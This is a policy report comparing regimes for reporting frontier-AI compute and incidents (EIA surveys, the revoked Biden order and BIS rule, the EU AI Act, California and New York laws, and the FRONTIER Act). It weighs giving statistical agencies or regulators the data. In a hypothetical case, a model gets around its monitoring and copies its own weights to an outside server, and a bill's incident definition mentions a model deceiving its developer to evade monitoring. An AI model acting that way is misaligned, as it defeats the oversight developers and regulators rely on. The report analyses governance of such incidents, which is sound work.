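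Most energy statistics describe the past, but the six months' notice covers future activity. This suits a regulator, who would rather learn about a risky model before the developer finishes training it.

BIS also changed some definitions. It dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, which a company might have avoided meeting by splitting its chips between two sites. It raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Training consists mostly of this step, so a developer that counted it as one could report about half the true total.

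BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with 8.7 hours for a data centre on the EIA's proposed form. BIS planned to use its existing OMB approval for industrial surveys, so unlike the EIA, it would not have had to seek emergency clearance. Companies that ignored the rule risked civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

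The public would not have seen companies' answers. More than seven months after sending out the first survey, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it.

### Why the order was easy to undo

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of a new order, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. The BIS rule was still a proposal then, and the quarterly reports never started.

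A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing the 1974 law behind the EIA's surveys would require both houses of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. Congress has left the EIA's survey power in place for half a century, even when it complained about the figures.

A finished BIS rule would have fallen in between. To withdraw a rule, a department normally has to publish a notice, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. This would probably have taken the new administration months, though it could have stopped sending out questions in the meantime. The rule also cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority, so the order's repeal would have weakened the rule.

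The Defense Production Act outlasted the order, and a later president could use it to ask developers the same questions if Congress keeps renewing it. The interruption would still make the industry harder to follow, because a figure for 2024 is much less useful without one for 2025. A statute only partly protects against such gaps, as the EIA's staff losses and dropped reports in 2025 showed.

The Trump administration's AI oversight also rests on an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 (2026) expands voluntary national security oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require them to be licensed or approved. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as in effect the administration's current approach. It also reports that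 the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A new president could drop these arrangements as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

### Reporting in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and include information showing that the threshold has been or will be met. The first example of a training run, which used 10,000 chips for 100 days, takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer would have to notify the Commission of that run, but Biden's order would not have covered it.

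The developer must also document the compute, training time and energy used to train the model, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so the public can know a model is listed without knowing how much compute was used to train it. Developers that break the rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

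### State laws on frontier developers

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's strategy as removing obstacles to AI innovation, and notes that states have kept passing AI laws regardless. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

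California came first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish documents on their safety practices and created a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). Developers must report an incident within 15 days, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The public can read the safety documents but not the incident reports. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents that does not identify the companies. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties.

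New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in 2027, also requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents confidentially. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Both states use 10^26 operations to decide which models their laws cover, but neither requires developers to report the number of operations. Reading all of California's incident reports would reveal a good deal about what had gone wrong, but not the industry's total compute.

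### Federal bills in 2026

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft ran to 269 pages, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would require frontier developers to publish safety reports before releasing new models and to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation and quotes an industry objection to the draft's data-sharing requirements.

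Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since proposed a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within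 24 hours.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have further duties. They would normally have to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would also have to file a yearly statement identifying their main owners, and the government would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

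Developers would publish a report on each new model when they released the model. They could redact trade secrets or security details, but would have to justify the redactions and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about safety incidents. Readers could probably still identify many of the developers involved, because there are so few frontier developers and journalists cover serious incidents.

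The Under Secretary would have to limit access to incident and risk reports to staff with a "specific need to know". But state attorneys general could sign up to receive the same reports, and the reporting section does not stop them from using a report in another investigation. Justice Powell had worried that prosecutors would use the EIA's surveys in this way. State or federal attorneys general could also sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, for up to $1 million a day per violation. Refusing to report for a year could cost a developer $365 million, compared with about $4.8 million under the EIA's penalty.

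The FRONTIER Act's reporting section also doesn't require disclosure of how many operations a training run took. The Act uses the figure of 10^26 operations only to decide who is covered. A narrower bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to send reports to the Commerce Secretary.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bill would require developers of advanced models to get government approval before release, with independent organisations doing the testing. To approve a model, officials would have to know who developed it and how it performed in testing, so they would be using the information for a nonstatistical purpose.

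The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, so the government would rely less on written reports.

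The draft would also let CAISI require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to model development, as Hashim and colleagues quote it. Compute is the most obvious input to limit, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit without regular compute figures from each developer. Of the federal proposals, the draft would probably create the greatest need for data that a statistical agency would also want. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

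None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore have to report the same incident to the Commerce Department, California and New York.

### How these rules compare with an EIA survey

The table uses an EIA survey under CIPSEA because CIPSEA is the agency's strictest form of confidentiality. It leaves out the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts because they are mainly about approving or blocking models.

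| Regime | Legal power | Use of named answers | What the public sees | Enforcement | Under a new president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA survey under CIPSEA | Federal energy law of 1974 | Statistics only | Totals | Up to $13,273 a day; court orders | Law remains; staff and funding may not |
| 2023 order and BIS proposal | Defense Production Act, through an executive order | Defence and AI safety policy | No company answers | Civil and criminal penalties | Trump revoked the order on his first day |
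| EU AI Act | EU legislation | Regulation by the Commission | List of models with systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No direct effect |
| California and New York laws | State legislation | Oversight by state offices | Developers' safety documents; yearly incident report in California | Civil penalties | Laws remain unless Congress overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal legislation, if passed | Oversight by the Commerce Department and state attorneys general | Redacted model reports; list of large developers | Up to $1 million a day per violation; court orders | Only Congress could repeal it |

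### The dispute over compute thresholds

Compute is a convenient trigger for reporting because, when a developer books the chips, it knows roughly how many operations a training run will take. A regulator can therefore ask about a model before training starts. It could apply a threshold based on the model's abilities only after the developer ran tests, which might not happen until training was well under way. A high compute threshold also spares most universities and small companies from reporting.

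Critics object that the number of training operations is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question, and the model's training total includes none of that extra computing.

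Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest training runs still tend to produce the newest abilities, which are the ones regulators most need warning of. Developers who reach the threshold also only have to answer questions, so a harmless model above it means just some paperwork. These are good arguments for thresholds as an early warning, but they are less reassuring about an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, since smaller and cheaper models will later make it available to many more people.

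Cheaper chips bring more companies above a fixed threshold. In 2024, BIS believed that a threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use". A training run of that size would take about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $93 million, which many large companies that are not frontier developers could easily afford. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by reserving its heavier duties for companies with high revenue and AI spending.

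The FRONTIER Act would also have the Under Secretary review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account more efficient chips and training methods. The Under Secretary could only raise them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. Biden's order let the Commerce Secretary move the threshold in either direction, and the EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. Setting a threshold in statute makes it harder for a hostile president to remove, though it also limits a competent regulator's ability to correct it.

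Developers and regulators can also disagree about what to count. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to a model, so a developer could not stay below the reporting threshold by splitting one large training run into stages. But it does not close the loophole of having another model write the training data. A developer could also stop just short of 10^26 operations. An unusual number of runs slightly below the threshold would suggest that developers were doing this, but regulators who receive reports only on runs above it would not see them.

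## Whether a statistical agency should hold frontier AI data

A developer is probably more willing to describe a dangerous training run to an agency that cannot use the answer against it. But the promise of confidentiality that makes the developer willing also stops the agency from warning anyone who could act. Energy statistics agencies rarely face this conflict because a refinery's monthly stocks seldom reveal an emergency, whereas figures on frontier AI might.

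### One confidential form

A hypothetical developer, Alder, must file a yearly form showing how it used its 60,000 Nvidia B200 chips each month. In March, it files a form listing 13 million idle chip-hours for the previous June, about 30 per cent of that month's total, so an analyst phones to check. An engineer explains that Alder halted a training run for nine days after the model got around its monitoring and copied part of its own weights to an outside server. Alder then finished the run, which took about 2.8 × 10^26 operations. Alder has told no authority about the run or the incident.

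If Alder answered under the CIPSEA pledge, the analyst can correct the form and add the chip-hours to the national total, but can do little else. CIPSEA has no exception for emergencies. Even hinting to a regulator that it should inspect Alder would use the answer for a nonstatistical purpose, and the analyst could go to prison for it. The agency can ask Alder for consent to share the facts and remind every developer of its legal duty to report incidents, but Alder can refuse the request and ignore the reminder. A regulator that heard about the incident some other way could still demand Alder's own records.

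Under the EIA's rules for its refinery report, any federal agency could obtain Alder's answer with the company's name attached. But the agency would have to ask, and nobody outside the statistical agency would know there was anything to ask for. A regulator could solve this with a standing request for every developer's form, but Alder's lawyers would know about that request. They would probably enter the idle hours as maintenance and keep engineers from taking the analyst's call.

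A regulator would not have to wait for the form. California's law would give Alder 15 days to report the episode, if it met the law's definition of an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. Officials could ask for the logs the day they learned of the episode, find out who controlled the outside server, and warn other developers about the same weakness, because they would have made no promise that prevented this. But Alder would have a strong incentive to decide that the episode was not an incident.

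The incident was already nine months old when the form arrived, and sharing the form freely would not have changed that. A yearly survey is too slow to warn anyone about incidents, so the pledge does less harm in those cases than it first appears to. The pledge matters more for the unreported run, because Alder may still be using the finished model in March, and the form may be the only government record of the run's size.

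Congress could add an exception to the pledge for imminent danger to life, perhaps requiring a judge's approval. The exception would sometimes help in a case like Alder's, where an engineer talks without thinking about the law. But a developer that had hidden an incident from a regulator would be unlikely to report it on a form subject to such an exception, and every other developer's lawyers would start asking what else the exception might cover. The agency would probably lose more in candour than it gained in warnings.

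### The same dispute in offshore drilling

The US government faced a similar choice with data on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves and steel rams that seal an oil well when oil or gas surges up it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, required operators to report failures of this equipment. BSEE came to rely on SafeOCS, a reporting system run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a statistical agency that does not police oil companies. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics says it started the system in 2015 for voluntary reports of near misses, and that it protects the source data from legal discovery. Because the reports fall under CIPSEA, SafeOCS withholds identifiable data from the public and from other agencies, including BSEE, which sponsors the system.

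By 2022 the regulator, BSEE, wanted to see the failure reports itself. It explained in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022) that it might not learn of some failures until the statisticians' annual report. It also wanted to know which companies had more failures than average, a possible sign of poor maintenance, and it could not learn this from a table of trends.

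The American Petroleum Institute (2022) and six other trade groups objected that CIPSEA encourages "full and frank reporting" and that the statisticians could report to BSEE more often. They also said that BSEE already knew about failures from rig inspections, daily reports, and the notices operators send when they pull a blowout preventer out of the water. These arguments are in tension, because if BSEE already knows about the failures, an operator has little to lose by sending it a copy of the report.

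The 2023 final rule required operators to report to BSEE as well as to the designated third party. Under guidance from BSEE (2024), an operator must notify the regulator in writing within 30 days of identifying a failure and file the same notice with SafeOCS. In February 2026, BSEE proposed to drop its own copy again. It expected no harm to safety and said it would still have access to results and trends. It estimated that the whole package of changes would save the industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year, which is very little in exchange for losing the ability to see whose equipment keeps failing.

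Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) shows how closely the drilling rules have followed elections, with revisions in 2019 under Trump and 2023 under Biden, and another proposal in Trump's second term. A law on AI data should therefore specify who can see named reports rather than leave that to each administration. The drilling rules could also provide some evidence, which the AI debate lacks, on whether confidentiality makes companies franker. Since October 2023, operators have written reports that the regulator can read, and comparing the number and detail of those reports with earlier ones would be a fairly direct test.

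### Four possible arrangements

Giving a statistical agency sole responsibility for frontier AI data as a whole is a hypothetical option, since Maksimov's proposal covers only data centres' electricity. The offshore oil companies wanted a similar arrangement for data on their own equipment failures. The main advantage is that one body would define the terms, question every company in the same way and keep the series going for years. Developers would also have less reason to slant their answers. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (Hawes, Eltinge and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle behind this to a 1977 privacy commission, which used the term "functional separation" for keeping the statistical use of someone's data apart from decisions about that person.

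The same history gives some reason to doubt how much a promise of confidentiality increases candour. In a 2008 study that Hawes and colleagues cite, many people who had read such a promise still thought the agency would share their answers with the rest of the government. Earlier research suggests that stronger promises can make people more suspicious. A frontier developer's lawyers are less likely to misread the pledge. The main objection to relying on a statistical agency alone, as Alder illustrates, is that the country would have excellent records of dangerous incidents but no official who could respond to them.

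**A regulator or security agency alone** has more supporters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes growing agreement among experts that developers should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that regulators routinely collect information, and that industry is less likely to influence them than to influence standard-setting bodies. A regulator can act on what it reads, and its staff learn about the technology from each report. A security agency, such as the National Security Agency in the 2026 Senate bill, would probably be best at keeping foreign spies out.

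A regulator asks for what it needs to enforce its rules. Its records would cover only training runs above a legal threshold, and their coverage would change whenever the threshold did. The public might see very little of the data. The Commerce Department never published its 2024 survey of AI developers, and an intelligence agency would publish even less. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* warns that when governments have promised full confidentiality for reports on products already on sale, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. A regulator also has a reason to keep its incident count low, since a rising count can look like its own failure.

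Private trackers estimate chips and compute from public information. They are quick and often good, but they have no right to see a developer's records. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea but argues that the market is growing faster than the rules for it. California now lets its government designate such bodies, though developers don't have to use them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

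Outside testers can look at a model before release and can hire specialists whom a government would struggle to recruit. They can also examine things a developer would not report on a form, such as how its safeguards fail under attack. Their great weakness is that they depend on the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers limit testers' access and give them very little time, and that the small pool of evaluators shares social circles and opinions with the developers' staff. They propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, that its administrator choose the tester, and that a separate authority settle disputes over access. Much of this arrangement does not exist yet. Even if it did, nobody could build national statistics from the results, because each finding should apply only to one version of a system in one kind of use.

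**Trends could go to a statistical body and named safety reports to a regulator.** This option is also mostly constructed for this report, though several people have proposed something close to it. Kalkar and colleagues would give full findings to the tested company and an oversight body, and to regulators where someone must correct a problem, but would give policymakers in general anonymous aggregates. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix 2021) distinguishes AI institutions that analyse from those that investigate, and allows for hybrids. Offshore operators have reported to both kinds of agency since 2023.

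The split works only if data that identify a developer flow in one direction, from the regulator to the statisticians. A regulator can pass its reports to the statisticians, who already make statistics from tax and Social Security records that other agencies collected for their own purposes. But the statisticians must not give survey answers to the regulator. Developers would then know exactly which of their statements an enforcer could read.

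The drawbacks of this arrangement are that developers would answer some questions twice and the government would need two groups of scarce experts. Statisticians might also find that a developer had given the regulator a false figure and be unable to say so. Alder would have to report the incident within days and would face a penalty for hiding it, but if it hid the incident anyway, the analyst who learned the truth in March would still have to keep quiet. This is probably still the best of the four arrangements, because the regulator would miss only what developers illegally withhold, and regulators can look for those developers in other ways, such as through cloud providers' records and electricity meters.

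Stix also warns that new institutions are hard to change once created, which is a reason to start with existing agencies where they fit and to fix in law only the direction of data flow.

### Where frontier AI differs from energy

#### Few firms

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) names just seven companies in describing who dominates AI. With so few respondents, even a national total may fail the p-percent rule. The agency can instead publish growth without levels. Suppose five developers' combined compute rises from 100 units to 180, and the agency announces only the 80 per cent increase. A developer that went from 25 units to 45 learns that its rivals together also grew by 80 per cent, but not from what level. But the published figure would not show how much compute the country has, and a rival with a good estimate for one year could use the growth rate to estimate the next.

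One advantage of a small industry is that staff could visit every developer in person. An agency should still plan on needing approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even though there may be fewer than ten frontier developers. The Act covers identical questions put to ten or more people or companies, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes, but OMB's regulations presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches ten.

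#### Changing definitions

AI lacks a unit of measurement as stable as the barrel of oil, which is the same size every year. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared AI measurement to a car industry without horsepower, in which one company advertises "foxpower" and another "flypower". Counting computing operations only partly solves this, because many chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use numbers with half as many digits. Two developers could therefore do the same work and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

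*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says that an agency needs a new information request each time it changes its safety requirements. An AI survey could keep a fixed core of countable items, such as chips by model, chip-hours and electricity, and put everything else in a short supplement. The agency would renew the core unchanged and rewrite only the supplement. The most topical questions would then have the shortest history, and users would have to accept breaks in those series. Facts that officials observe directly are exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act, so government testers could change what they look for without waiting for clearance.

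#### Events that matter within days

The EIA publishes gas storage figures within days of collecting them, which shows that a statistical agency can work fast when it is funded to do so. An AI agency could survey chip use every month instead of every year. The EIA expects its data centre form to take 8.7 hours, so filing a similar form monthly would take each respondent about 104 hours a year, roughly twice what a refinery spends on its monthly report. A frontier developer could manage that, but it is a lot to ask of a small data centre, so only the largest owners should have to file monthly.

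Even a monthly survey would be too slow for incidents, and so would the drilling regulator's timetable. An offshore operator has 30 days to report a failure, and can take 90 days to begin its investigation and another 120 to finish. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a developer on that schedule could release three more models before anyone had explained the failure. Incident reports therefore need deadlines in hours or days. The regulator would need staff to read reports at night and at weekends, and would have to handle some false alarms.

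#### Data that foreign spies want

A database of every developer's chips, sites and training runs would be an attractive target for theft. Published totals can also cause harm without naming anyone. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave US war agencies counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which they used to decide where to round people up for internment. Those counts exposed people rather than companies, but a local total for AI compute could likewise show a foreign intelligence service which building to break into.

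The agency could reduce the risk by collecting less. It needs figures for chip-hours and operations, but not training methods or detailed descriptions of training data. It could also keep site addresses in a separate system from compute figures, and require security clearances for anyone who sees both. Requiring clearances would slow hiring and reduce the number of outside researchers. The EIA relies heavily on contractors to handle its protected data, but an AI agency could not give so many people access. Intelligence officials would also press the agency to publish less, and someone independent would have to judge whether their requests were justified.

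### Which data should go where

The table below applies the split to six kinds of data. It is a construction, not an existing proposal.

| Data | Who collects them | Who sees named answers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Statistical agency | Its own staff and sworn agents | National total or growth rate |
| Electricity use | EIA; grid operators for large sites | EIA staff; grid planners for their own registry | National and regional totals |
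| Training compute | Regulator for the largest runs; statistical agency for all use of chips | Regulator sees only reports made to it; statisticians see both | Total compute, in ranges if necessary |
| Business use | Census Bureau, with usage totals from AI providers | Statistical staff | Shares by industry and size of firm |
| Incidents | Regulator | Regulator and statisticians | Counts and rates |
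| Test results | Independent testers | Developer and regulator | A short statement on each system tested |

A statistical agency is well suited to collecting data on how many chips each company holds, because the government rarely needs to act against a company over its chip count. The agency needs complete answers from suppliers and owners so that it can compare the chips sold with the chips installed. Officials who enforce export controls need company names, but they can use their own powers to question chip sellers.

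The EIA is already a suitable collector of data on electricity use. Senators Warren and Hawley recommended that it make the information it collects public to establish confidence in its surveys, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Publishing totals and methods would do much to establish that confidence, but publishing each site's answers would break the CIPSEA pledge. Grid planners can rely on their own registries for information on named sites.

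Training compute should be reported to both bodies. A regulator needs to know about a very large run while it can still ask questions about it. Statisticians need data on smaller runs too, so they can tell whether developers are using less compute overall or just staying below the threshold. Comparing the two sets of reports might also help the regulator detect runs it wasn't told about, such as Alder's. Suppose developers report large runs totalling 20 × 10^26 operations to the statisticians but only 17.2 × 10^26 to the regulator. The missing 2.8 × 10^26 is Alder's run, so publishing the exact gap would reveal what Alder told the statisticians. The statistical agency could perhaps publish that the regulator's reports cover between 75 and 90 per cent of the total, as a measure of their quality. The regulator would then know to question every developer again. Alder's lawyers might argue that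 this indirectly discloses its answer, so Congress should say in advance whether the agency may do it.

**Business use** is the easiest case for ordinary statistics because it involves thousands of firms and any one answer poses little danger. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests asking the companies that host models how much each industry and region uses them. As a precedent, it cites the payment data that card companies already supply to Britain's Office for National Statistics. Hosts may object that the figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors. The hosts' totals would also miss firms that run freely downloadable models on their own machines, so the Census Bureau would still need to survey businesses.

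Companies should report incidents to a regulator within days, in reports that identify the company. The statistical agency should receive copies and calculate incident rates, because 40 incidents is half the rate it was if use of AI has doubled. The agency should also publish how closely companies monitored for misuse, because a developer that must report how many accounts it closed for misuse can lower that number by checking less often.

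Test results should go from independent testers to the regulator, which can decide how a failure affects the model's release. People would learn very little from averages across models, and publishing the details could help an attacker. Kalkar and colleagues would let a tester report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass a test by withholding information. The public statement should include any such finding, since customers may otherwise assume that a system passed every test it took.
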